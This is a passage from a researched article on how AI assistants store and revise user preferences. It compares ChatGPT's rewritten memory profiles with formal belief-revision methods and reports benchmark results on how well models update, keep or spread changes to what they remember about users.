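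The success rates in the table are percentages from The Decoder, except for the 2025 figure on preferences, which comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*.

| Objective | Saved memories (2024) | Saved memories and early dreaming (2025) | New dreaming (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry context forward | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Follow preferences | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Stay current | – | 52.2 | 75.1 |

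The gains are large, and the largest since 2025 is in staying current, the weakness that dreaming was supposed to fix. But the newest system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in its announcement. It also doesn't say whether the same language model answered them in all three years, so part of the improvement may come from better models rather than better memory.

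None of the tests OpenAI describes involves a user who changes their mind, which is their main limitation for belief revision. A memory that stored "vegetarian" and could never change it would pass the test about meal ideas. The tests of staying current come closer, but in those the old information goes out of date because time passes, and the model doesn't have to decide how much of it a new statement overrides.

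### What users and outsiders can check

OpenAI explains what goes into the profile and how a user can correct it. Neither its announcement nor its help page explains how the model chooses between conflicting statements, or whether it rereads the original chats each time or starts from its previous profile.

A model that rereads the original chats has a new chance to correct earlier mistakes, but one that works from its last profile can't recover a lost detail unless the user mentions it again. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing any given detail, a nut allergy that the user mentioned only once, at the start, has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites.

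The user may not notice such a loss. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers, but the summary can omit details that are less relevant or come from sources it doesn't display individually. The sources listed under a response may also be incomplete. If the allergy is missing from the summary, the user can't tell whether ChatGPT has lost it or just left it out.

Some users miss the list for this reason. *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, argues that saved memories worked because they were separate entries that a user could inspect and control. The user who wrote it had relied on them as lasting settings for complicated work, because ChatGPT's custom instructions had too little space. In belief revision terms, this user wants a belief base. With separate entries, a user can compare the list before and after a change to see which are gone.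 When a model rewrites a page of prose, the user has to check whether each old detail survives somewhere in the new wording.

Claude and Gemini have also been able to draw on a user's past chats since 2025. Anthropic has since given its agents a process that it, too, calls dreaming. According to Glasp, a software company, this process writes its conclusions to files that people can read and audit, whereas ChatGPT's users see only a summary. Glasp also reports that in tests at Harvey, a legal AI company, task completion rose about sixfold once agents could carry workarounds between sessions. That is evidence that agents benefit from remembering how to do a task, which is a different problem from following a person's changing tastes.

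Letta, which grew out of a 2023 research project called MemGPT, has the agent edit its own memory as it works. The agent's context contains labelled blocks of text, including one about the user, and the agent has tools to add to a block or replace part of it. It can override an old line as soon as the user contradicts it, but it decides during a conversation, usually without rereading previous conversations. A background process reacts more slowly but can weigh a remark against months of earlier ones.

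### What prose can record

The best argument for this design is that ordinary language conveys things about a preference that a formal store tends to lose. "I used to love sushi" and "I love sushi" differ only in tense. "Oh good, another salad" may be sarcastic. "No phone calls, unless it's my mother" includes an exception. A store of separate facts needs a field for each of these features, and its designer has to anticipate them all. A language model can write in a prose profile that the user gave up meat in 2024, began eating fish this spring and still won't cook it at home.

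In OpenAI's demonstration of planning a trip to Singapore, ChatGPT treats strong air conditioning as an absolute requirement in a hotel. It says that hawker centres (open-air food halls) are worth visiting but, because this user dislikes cramped seating, not ideal except at quiet times. The preference about hawker centres has a strength, a reason and an exception. OpenAI chose the example to show its product at its best, but a note reading "dislikes hawker centres" would have led to worse advice.

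Prose also suits conflicts that aren't logical contradictions. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of two contradictory saved memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", but both can be true. A procedure that checks only for logical contradictions would keep both, as Vacuity requires. A reader who knows that a sprained ankle makes running difficult would infer that the training has probably stopped, at least for a while. A logician could add "people with sprained ankles don't train for marathons" as a background premise, but no one could write down every such premise for every user.

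Supporters can add that the alternatives already depend on a language model. In Kumiho, a model's choice of title determines whether one preference replaces another, and Park's proofs cover only what happens after that choice. If the system has to trust a model with the hardest judgement, it may seem pointless to follow that judgement with a rigid procedure.

That last step doesn't follow, because interpreting a remark and working out its consequences are different tasks, and a model could be good at the first but unreliable at the second. An accountant who understands every receipt still uses a spreadsheet to add them up. Whether a preference memory needs a similar tool for revision depends on how well models revise when the meaning of the new information is already clear.

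### Do models revise rationally on their own?

Researchers have tested this mainly with logic problems. An early study, *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024), tested about 30 models on Belief-R, a set of problems in which new information sometimes required a change of conclusion and sometimes did not. Models that were good at changing their conclusions often did worse when they should have kept them, so a model can score well on taking in new information and still change its conclusions too often.

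*AGM-Bench* tests the postulates directly with 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled complexity. The scenarios cover Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation, which requires beliefs unrelated to the new information to stay as they are. They also cover the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated change. The paper evaluates seven models that were at the frontier at the time, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

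All seven met Success and Consistency at high rates, but they systematically broke Inclusion and Preservation, the conditions that guard against changing too much. The same faults in a user's profile would be hard to notice from a single answer. For example, the assistant could correctly say that the user now eats fish, and the profile could read smoothly, even though the update had added a taste for sushi that nobody mentioned and deleted the preference for window seats.

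The models did worse over a series of revisions. They kept information that the scenario had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision but deteriorated faster over several. This is a particular worry for a memory that a model rewrites continually, because one good rewrite is only weak evidence that the fiftieth will be good.

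### Keeping still, correcting and ignoring

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can go wrong. In its benchmark, BeliefTrack, a model gets a fixed list of possibilities and must say which ones remain after each piece of evidence. In one of the two tasks, the possibilities are rules about groups of three numbers, such as "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10". In the other, they are faults in an electrical circuit, and the evidence is meter readings. A program computes the correct answer at every turn.

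Suppose a model learns that the numbers 3, 8, 1 fit a hidden rule. They don't ascend but add up to 12, so it should cross out "the numbers ascend" and keep "the sum is greater than 10". If the model is later told that this was a mistake and 3, 8, 1 does not fit, it has to cross out the sum rule and restore the ascending rule, unless other evidence excludes it. Likewise, when a user says "you misunderstood, I never minded fish", an assistant has to restore whatever the misunderstanding led it to rule out.

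Xu and colleagues call it a Failed Stay when new evidence only confirms the old and the model changes its answer anyway. A Failed Update means that the model gets the answer wrong after a correction. In a Failed Isolation, irrelevant remarks upset an answer that the model would otherwise have got right. These are the failure rates, in per cent, for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with about 9 billion parameters:

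| Task and failure | Unaided | With instructions | Trained on the other task | Trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: Failed Stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| Rules: Failed Update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 34.0 | 8.0 |
| Rules: Failed Isolation | 83.7 | 81.4 | 41.9 | 18.6 |
| Circuits: Failed Stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Circuits: Failed Update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| Circuits: Failed Isolation | 95.4 | 81.4 | 34.9 | 16.3 |

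An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed 97% to 99% of the cases in every category when unaided.

The scoring makes these rates look worse than what a user would experience. Xu and colleagues ran every case several times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. With four runs, a model that failed one run in five would fail about 59% of cases. To pass, the model also had to name exactly the right set of possibilities.

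The instructions in the second column gave the model the correct procedure, which was to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore everything else, recheck every possibility and restore any that a correction had made possible again. With these instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all six measures, but Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse on four of them. So a builder can't count on fixing a model's revisions by describing the postulates in its prompt.

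Training worked much better. The program that had the correct answers rewarded the model for coming close to them, and failures fell sharply, even on the task that the model hadn't trained on. This suggests that revision is partly a general skill, which is encouraging for people who want models to do the revising. But the method needs correct answers to compare against, which nobody has for a person's preferences.

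The untrained models drifted from a correct answer more often as they saw more redundant evidence, and they failed to act on a correction more often the later it arrived. Users may correct an assistant months after the original mistake. Xu and colleagues also found that a model could rank a correct possibility first when asked to order the candidates, yet leave it out of its answer. Similarly, a model might answer correctly when asked about the user's diet but omit the diet from the profile it writes.

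### From puzzles to profiles

Both benchmarks test whether a model that knows what new information means will change only what it should, and the models tested often failed. Neither benchmark tests the best argument for a rewritten profile, because the evidence comes in a fixed form with a plain meaning, so a model gains nothing from understanding irony or having background knowledge.

Most of those models are also weaker than the ones available now. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from January 2025, and the detailed BeliefTrack results come from two small models. However, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.2 on 135 of the number problems, with irrelevant remarks added, and found substantial errors in all three. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but those that remain may still do harm, because a profile covers years of conversations and the model may rewrite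 it hundreds of times.

Real preferences could be easier to track than the puzzles in one respect, because a model's training data contains far more about how people eat than about arbitrary rules for number triples, and a profile can be useful without being exactly right. They are also harder, because BeliefTrack specifies what counts as evidence and what counts as noise, while real conversations don't. Its noise includes flattery, claims of authority and emotional pressure, but when a user writes "ugh, fish again", the emotion is the evidence of what they prefer. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much of this could become less responsive to what a user wants, so the training that helped with circuits might do harm here.

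A builder can look for these faults in a profile without a formal store. To test Vacuity, the builder can have the model write a profile from a long history, add the remark about quiet restaurants, have it write the profile again and check that nothing has disappeared. Rephrasing the remark and comparing the resulting profiles would test Extensionality. The AGM postulates assume that the same beliefs and the same new sentence always lead to the same result, but a language model can write two different profiles from the same chats. The builder would first have to run the model several times on an identical history to measure this variation, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the remark.

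## Whether the latest statement should always win

Most of the memory systems described so far let new information override old. Kumiho moves its "current" tag to the newest revision, and Zep puts an end date on any fact that a new one contradicts. The formal counterpart is Success, the postulate that an agent accepts every new sentence. Success applies to a sentence that someone has already extracted from a message, whereas working systems apply "newest wins" to their software's interpretation of the message, including any mistakes.

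### Four messages from a vegetarian

Suppose the memory holds two notes, "eats no meat" and "eats no fish", and the user sends one of these messages. The second column shows what a careless reader might extract, and the third shows what the user told the assistant.

| Message | Hasty input | Better input |
|---|---|---|
| "I've started eating fish." | The user eats fish. | The user eats fish. |
| "I'll have the salmon tonight." | The user eats fish. | The user is eating fish tonight. |
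| "Add a chicken curry, my brother's staying." | The user eats meat. | The user's brother eats meat. |
| "My sister's telling people I eat fish now." | The user eats fish. | The sister says that the user eats fish. |

An assistant that accepts the hasty inputs handles only the lasting change correctly. The better inputs prevent most of the errors without changing the Success postulate. "The user's brother eats meat" conflicts with nothing in the memory, so Success requires adding it and Vacuity requires keeping the user's own diet as it was. The error in the guest case comes entirely from how the message was turned into an input.

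A stored note might say "eats no fish" when the user mentions having salmon tonight. If the note means "never eats fish", the two conflict, and a memory that can only keep or delete whole lines has to delete the note. Tomorrow it will have no record of whether the user eats fish. If the note means "doesn't normally eat fish", there is no conflict and the note stays. The builder therefore has to interpret the old statement as carefully as the new one.

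The assistant can be fairly sure that the sister made the remark, but not that she is right. When it revises by "the sister says that the user eats fish", it selects the most plausible situations in which she says so. If "she says it and is wrong" has rank 1 and "she says it and is right" has rank 2, the first is more plausible, and the assistant goes on believing that the user eats no fish. If the ranks are reversed, it starts suggesting fish.

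A defender of Success can use this method for any doubtful message by always choosing an input that is certain, such as "the user ordered salmon". The postulate then holds, but it guarantees only that the assistant believes the user placed the order. Whether the assistant concludes that the user's diet has changed depends on the ranking.

### Operations that can refuse an input

Memories often store "eats fish" rather than "the sister said so", which makes operations that can turn a sentence down useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a sentence that contradicts its beliefs only if the sentence has more value as information than the beliefs it contradicts. For a belief base A, this takes two steps:

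A ? p = (A ∪ {p})!

Semi-revision adds the new sentence p to the list, then applies an operation written "!", which restores consistency by removing the more dispensable sentences, possibly including p itself. If the sister's "eats fish" is added to "eats no meat" and "eats no fish", the assistant has to drop one of the two sentences about fish, and it should drop the sister's if it values the user's own statements more. "Eats no meat" stays because it plays no part in the contradiction. Semi-revision does not guarantee that a correction takes effect, so if a user had often and firmly refused fish, the assistant might reject a real change of diet. The two-step method also works only on a belief base.

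Credibility-limited revision decides before adding anything. The builder specifies a set C of credible sentences, and the rule is

K ? p = K ∗ p, if p is in C

K ? p = K, otherwise.

A sentence in C, the set of credible sentences, gets an ordinary AGM revision, and any other sentence changes nothing. One problem for an assistant is that C doesn't account for who is speaking. "The user eats fish" should be more credible from the user than from the sister, so the builder needs a separate C for each source. Another problem is that a rejected sentence leaves the belief set K unchanged, so the same sentence will be rejected again, and ten orders of salmon have no more effect than one.

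David Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, is a related method that has a set of core beliefs no input can remove. It would suit a nut allergy, since a guest's order of satay could never lead the assistant to conclude that the user eats peanuts. But until somebody took the allergy out of the core, the assistant would also reject the user's own message that they had outgrown it.

Selective revision can accept part of an input. A function g first weakens the sentence, and the agent revises by what is left:

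K ∘ p = K ∗ g(p)

In the intended cases, g(p) follows logically from p, so the function can discard information but not add any. Suppose the software misreads the salmon order as "the user eats fish every night from now on". That implies "the user is eating fish tonight", so g can reduce it to that weaker claim. It can't repair the misreading of the curry order this way. "The user eats meat" doesn't imply anything about what the brother eats, so g can only discard it. The drawback of selective revision is that the user may believe the assistant accepted the whole message when it accepted only part of it.

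None of these operations includes a way of judging credibility. An assistant would have to judge it by who made the claim, whether the user stated the preference or the software inferred it from an order, who the food is for, and whether words such as "tonight" limit the preference. Only a language model can read most of those cues at scale, so the hard decision still falls to the model, as in Kumiho, though a builder can test that decision as a separate step, as with StateGraph.

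### Letting evidence accumulate

If the assistant has stored "eats no fish" and the user orders salmon once, that order is not enough to overturn the stored preference, but it is still evidence the assistant should keep. Supporters of graded memories would have the assistant store how well the evidence supports each preference and update that with every new observation.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user eats no fish, so the odds that the user does are 1 to 19. Suppose also that a fish order is five times as likely from somebody who eats fish as from somebody who doesn't but sometimes orders for guests. By Bayes' rule, each order multiplies the odds by five:

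| Evidence | Odds that the user eats fish | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One order | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| Two orders | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| Three orders | 125 to 19 | 87% |

In a graded memory, one fish order barely changes the probability that the user eats fish and three change it a great deal, with no need for a rule about exceptions. If a user who has started eating fish is a thousand times more likely to say "I've started eating fish" than one who hasn't, that one sentence raises the probability to 98%. On this view, Success is roughly right for plain statements by the user, because they are such strong evidence, and wrong for anything weaker. But multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the orders are independent. Three orders during one visit from a brother who loves salmon are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the memory still has to record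 who the food was for.

HabitusMem stores that information as text in the evidence, scope and status fields of its records, without numerical probabilities. For each request, a trained model with 9 billion parameters writes new records from the raw history. On PersonaMem-v2, a multiple-choice test of personalised answers, an agent using these records answered 53.7% of questions correctly, compared with 48.9% using the best competing compact memory and 56.9% using the whole history. A second agent also did better with these records than with competing compact memories, by a similar margin.

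The evidence, scope and status fields account for little of that lead. When Lu and colleagues trained a version that wrote plain notes without them, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points with one agent and 1.9 with the other. Withholding the user's request from the writer lowered accuracy by about 14 points with each agent.

PersonaMem-v2 is also a poor test of how a memory handles the latest statement. The writer saw only the beginning of each history, and accuracy with the first agent fell by 3 points when most of the space went to recent messages instead. Without the training task that teaches the writer to replace old claims, accuracy rose slightly with that agent and fell slightly with the other.

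A smaller experiment by the same team more closely resembles the vegetarian's four messages. The team changed one element of a short history and checked whether the answer changed with it. The two agents, built on Qwen and DeepSeek models, saw only the memory and the question. The table shows correct answers out of ten.

| What the history contains | Full records, Qwen | Full records, DeepSeek | Plain notes, Qwen |
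|---|---|---|---|
| A newer preference has replaced the old one | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The preference holds only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| The user bought the item as a gift | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agents handled lasting changes well. The second row suggests that recording a scope helps, provided the agent follows it. All ten full records included the condition, but the DeepSeek agent mostly ignored it.

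The gift scores make the results look worse than they are. In the published example, the user says "I've really gotten into jasmine tea lately", later buys some for a sister's birthday, and then asks what to pick up for themselves. The answer key counts jasmine tea as wrong, though most friends would suggest it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the key is strict, and found that every memory recorded the gift correctly.

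### Weighted alternatives

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Memory* that a memory which stores one conclusion per observation reinforces its own mistakes. For example, an agent that has stored "API X failed" after a few timeouts stops trying the API, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary. Their system, BeliefMem, instead stores several candidate conclusions about the same attribute, each with a score between 0 and 1, and shows the agent all of them.

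A new candidate starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation of strength Δ supports a candidate with score p, the new score is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99.

If "eats no fish" has a score of 0.8 and the user repeats it with strength 0.7, the new score is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.94. The scores of rival candidates don't have to add up to 1. A language model assigns the strengths, and Liao and colleagues describe the stored values as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities.

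BeliefMem scores its conclusions, but its rule for contradictions is much cruder than the graded view. When an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25, whatever it was before. Suppose the user has turned down fish so often that "eats no fish" stands at 0.99. If the user then orders salmon and the model extracts "eats fish", the old conclusion falls to 0.25 and the new one enters at 0.7 or more, so a single order outranks all the earlier refusals. BeliefMem keeps the old conclusion visible, which gives the agent a chance to notice the conflict, but its ranking follows the newest observation almost as strictly as a memory that overwrites. Reducing the old score in proportion to the strength of the new evidence would be closer to the argument for graded memory.

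BeliefMem still did well on the benchmarks. On LoCoMo, which tests questions about long conversations, its average word-overlap score with GPT-4o-mini was 42.4, compared with a published 41.0 for Mem0. With GPT-4o, the scores were 42.9 and 39.7. An agent using BeliefMem to do chores in a simulated household succeeded 58.7% of the time with the full set of memories and 59.9% with half of them. The best rival succeeded 54.0% of the time.

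Replacing the weighted candidates with single conclusions cut the LoCoMo score from 42.4 to 22.6. Mem0 also stores single conclusions, yet it scored 35.2 in Liao and colleagues' own test, so the loss of probabilities probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Neither benchmark focuses on people whose preferences change, so the results don't show whether the rule about 0.25 helps or hurts in those cases.

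### Setting a valid preference aside

The assistant has to decide what to record about the salmon order and which preference to follow for dinner. It should follow the latest message tonight and return to the old preference tomorrow. Even if its memory stores everything correctly, it can still follow the wrong preference tonight.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user likes painfully hot food and asks what to order. In the first situation the user is eating alone, and in the second the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Choosing for someone else is the largest of the eight categories, with 296 pairs.

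Eight models took the test in two forms, choosing among four ready-made replies and writing their own. A model succeeded on a pair only if it used the preference where it applied and ignored it where it didn't. The figures are percentages of pairs for four of the eight models.

| Model | Succeeded when choosing a reply | Succeeded when writing | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
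| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

When these models write freely, their usual mistake is to give too much weight to the stored preference, not to the latest message. It helped somewhat to explain in the prompt that a preference can be true without applying. GPT-6 Astra's success rate in writing rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but it still used the preference in both answers in 54% of pairs. The explanation also made seven of the eight models less likely to choose the preference-based reply when that reply was appropriate.

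Some of these failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee elsewhere later. This counted as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well do that. A single language model graded every written answer. In a sample of 200 pairs, two people agreed on 99% of judgements about where the preference applied, but the sample came from revised materials, not the ones the models saw. Even so, a few arguable cases could hardly explain success rates below 20%.

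### When no statement should win

In PairPref the situation settles the matter. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a benchmark called TANGLE from cases in which the memory and the request leave it open. It has 541 cases of three kinds:

- Context (193 cases). Greg usually avoids alcohol from Sunday to Thursday and drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays. But he drank on a Wednesday before a day off and declined on a Friday before an early shift. What matters is whether he works the next day, and his question doesn't mention it.
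- Oscillation (121 cases). Ethan has started logging every expense three times and given up after about three weeks, two weeks and ten days. Between attempts he just checks his bank balance.
- Source (227 cases). Two bank employees tell Amina that she has a business account, and a printed summary from her accountant lists it as personal.

Under a "newest wins" rule, Ethan would set up the detailed budget again because that was his latest choice, although his history suggests he would soon abandon it. Other fixed rules do little better. A majority vote among the memories ties in 28% of the context cases. A program that looked for opposed wording detected only 18% of the conflicts, so a memory system that checks for plain contradictions would also miss most of them.

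Five models answered with all the relevant memories provided. Two other models graded each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for missing information, and sticking to the facts in memory. The best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. One grader's averages were 14.8 for context, 11.9 for sources and 10.8 for oscillation. All five models were weakest at asking for missing information. On the oscillation cases, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for recounting the history accurately but roughly 1 or less for matching their confidence to it.

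However, the marking favours questions, because any answer without one gets zero for asking. That includes an answer telling Greg that he should abstain if he works tomorrow and that moderate drinking may be fine if he doesn't, even though it covers both possibilities without troubling him. The totals therefore understate the value of conditional advice.

Yang and colleagues propose replacing fixed rules with a two-step policy. The model first works out what is unresolved and picks one of six actions, then writes the reply. It can commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask the user, recommend checking a source, postpone the decision or suggest a trial that is easy to reverse. It is told to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

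Claude Sonnet 5 chose a reversible trial in 68% of the oscillation cases and chose to check in 74% of the source cases, without knowing which type of case it faced. The policy improved the match between confidence and evidence in all three models tested with it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse elsewhere by about as much as it improved. The policy also requires a memory that has kept both sides of a conflict. Of the four memory systems in the study, Letta kept both sides in 92% of cases and Mem0 in 69%.

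### What a question costs

An assistant could avoid most of these mistakes by asking "Just for tonight, or do you eat fish now?" But if it asked after every order, few people would keep using it. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives some evidence of when people welcome a question. Three raters read each of 500 conversations, which spanned five languages, and picked the reply they liked best. The user's preference was established in some conversations, had become uncertain in others, and had been overturned by newer evidence in the rest. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to each kind of reply.

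| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Switches to the new preference | 1.2 | 9.5 | 26.2 |

Raters hardly ever wanted the assistant to ask about an established preference. When a preference had changed, they chose the reply that simply switched only about a quarter of the time, and one that asked or checked 45% of the time. This is evidence against always acting on the newest statement, although the changes could be fairly tentative. In the example, a user who prefers savoury food mentions having come to enjoy something sweet, which is much less definite than "I've started eating fish". The raters were also reading other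 people's conversations, so they never had to answer the questions or see them again the next day.

Eight models behaved quite differently from what the raters wanted. In 59% of uncertain cases and 52% of revised ones, their main strategy was to act on the stored preference. They could usually recognise a suitable reply among four candidates, and when Dey and colleagues told them which strategy to use, they carried it out 95% of the time. They were weaker at choosing a strategy unaided, which supports making that choice a separate step, as the TANGLE policy does. Extra instructions in the prompt mostly made the models more cautious in all types of cases. Training that rewarded the strategies people preferred worked better.

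None of these studies measures how much a question annoys the person who has to answer it. A simple calculation still shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the assistant's best guess has a probability q of being wrong, a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs c. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

q × L > c.

Suppose a wrong guess when booking a restaurant is four times as annoying as a question, so the assistant should ask only if q is above 25%. In the earlier example, the chance that the user ate fish was 21% after one order, 57% after two and 87% after three. After one order, the best guess is "no fish", which has a 21% chance of being wrong, so the assistant should not ask. After two orders, the best guess is "eats fish", which has a 43% chance of being wrong, so the assistant should ask. After three orders, that chance falls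 to 13% and the assistant can book without asking.

With a nut allergy, L is so large that the assistant should ask even when it is nearly certain. The assistant can often lower c by making a reply optional, as in "I've ordered the salmon and kept you down as vegetarian." A user whose diet has changed can correct the record in a few words, and everyone else can ignore the message.

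## How far a change should spread to other stored preferences

Suppose an assistant's memory contains the note "book rooftop restaurants" and the user says "I've hurt my knee". The next booking may involve four flights of stairs, so the injury brings an implied change, one that follows from what the user reports but that the user never states. The assistant can err by continuing to follow the rooftop note. It can also err by changing too much, for example by dropping the note that the user is vegetarian or concluding that they no longer like eating out.

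### The knee and the rooftop

The principle of minimal change protects the vegetarian note. Unfortunately it protects the rooftop note just as firmly. Suppose the belief base contains two sentences:

- r: rooftop restaurants suit the user.
- v: the user eats no meat.

The new sentence k is "the user has a bad knee". It contradicts neither r nor v, so Vacuity requires the assistant to add k and keep both. Applying update instead, which treats the injury as a change in the user, gives the same result, because in the closest situation with a bad knee, everything else about the user is unchanged, including the taste for rooftops.

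Now add two rules, with s for "the user can manage stairs":

- r → s: rooftop restaurants suit the user only if they can manage stairs.
- k → ¬s: somebody with a bad knee can't manage stairs.

Together with r, these rules imply ¬k, so the assistant can't accept k without dropping r or one of the rules. The vegetarian note doesn't help imply ¬k, so Core-Retainment forbids removing it. Minimal change now limits removals to the sentences that connect the knee with the rooftop.

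It still doesn't choose among those sentences; as with the vegetarian and the steak, the postulates leave that choice to the ranking. If the rules rank above the preference, the assistant drops the rooftop note. But many rooftop restaurants have a lift, in which case r → s was the mistake and the preference should stay.

Users sometimes supply the rule themselves, as in "if my knee plays up, book somewhere on the ground floor". *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, introduced a benchmark that includes such cases, because earlier benchmarks had tested changes only to facts that didn't depend on one another. In its Cascade task, the history contains a rule and a change that triggers it, and the memory system has to work out the new value. In its Absence task, something changes but no rule supplies a replacement, so the system should treat the old value as uncertain. The systems tested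 scored 3% on Cascade and 1% on Absence, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory.

The Cascade score is more surprising because the user has stated the rule, and *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) notes that the chains are only one or two steps long. Those systems therefore failed to spread a change even when doing so required no common sense.

### When nobody states the rule

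Nobody tells an assistant that broken legs interfere with cycling. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test whether models can supply such rules themselves. A new statement m conflicts with an old belief v, on their definition, when

m ⊨_K ¬v

which means that m rules out v given world knowledge K. Their other condition is that nobody in the conversation says outright that the old belief has lapsed.

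In belief revision terms, K is a set of background premises, like the one-value rules that a builder could add to Kumiho. Given K, "I broke my leg" contradicts "I cycle to work", so Vacuity no longer requires the assistant to keep the cycling note. Whoever chooses K therefore decides how far a change spreads, and the postulates work equally well with a large K or an empty one.

STALE has 400 scenarios, split evenly between co-referential and propagated conflicts. In a co-referential conflict, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg undermines the belief that the user cycles to work. The knee and the rooftop would also fall in this second group.

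Language models wrote the scenarios, and people with expertise in evaluating such models reviewed and edited them. The team then buried each pair of statements in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long. Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in all:

- Recognising the change: "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- Resisting an outdated premise: "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
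- Acting on the change: "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. Mem0 and LightMem, another memory system, ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% overall without them. CUPMem, the team's own prototype, ran on the same model.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | Mem0 | CUPMem |
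|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute: recognise | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 17.0 | 91.0 |
| Same attribute: resist | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same attribute: act | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 22.0 | 32.0 |
| Linked attribute: recognise | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 89.0 |
| Linked attribute: resist | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Linked attribute: act | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 43.0 |
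| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 8.3 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model, at 55.2%, though models released since may well do better. Models did worse when a change had to spread from one attribute to another. They also often recognised a change when asked about it but ignored it when making a plan. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, recognised 76% of the same-attribute changes but acted on only 39%.

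LightMem's records show that when a new statement arrived, the three old entries the system retrieved included the outdated one 60.5% of the time. The system identified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing changes, so nearly all of them stayed in memory alongside the new one. When a later question required acting on the change, the search returned the newer evidence 67.8% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases.

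Questions with an outdated premise caused the most failures. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem's model correctly answered that the user no longer lived in Seattle, but it started listing neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. The question had moved the old Seattle entry to the top of the search results, while the highest-ranked Austin entry was tenth.

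Some of these failures are less clear-cut than they appear from the scores, because a question is also evidence about the user's current situation. A user who asks for a scenic bike route to work tomorrow may have recovered, and an assistant whose memory always favors the latest statement would conclude that they have. Chao and colleagues reduce the problem by wording these questions as if a third party were asking and dating them to a time when the injury should still matter. With real users, an assistant would have to consider both that the user has recovered and that they are still injured, which it could do just by mentioning the leg in its reply.

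The scoring is otherwise fairly reliable. A language model graded the answers and agreed with people on 95.8% of a sample of 240. On the questions about acting, it rejected about one in six of the answers that people accepted, so the true scores on those questions are probably a little higher.

A more serious limitation is that every STALE scenario contains a real conflict. A system that replied "that may no longer be true" to every question about the past would pass all the recognition questions and probably most of the questions with an outdated premise. STALE therefore measures how often a system keeps applying outdated preferences, but not how often it discards preferences that are still current.

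### Explicit links

The most cautious way to spread a change is to follow only links that are already recorded. Kumiho does this with its "depends on" links, so a note without a link to the changed one stays as it is.

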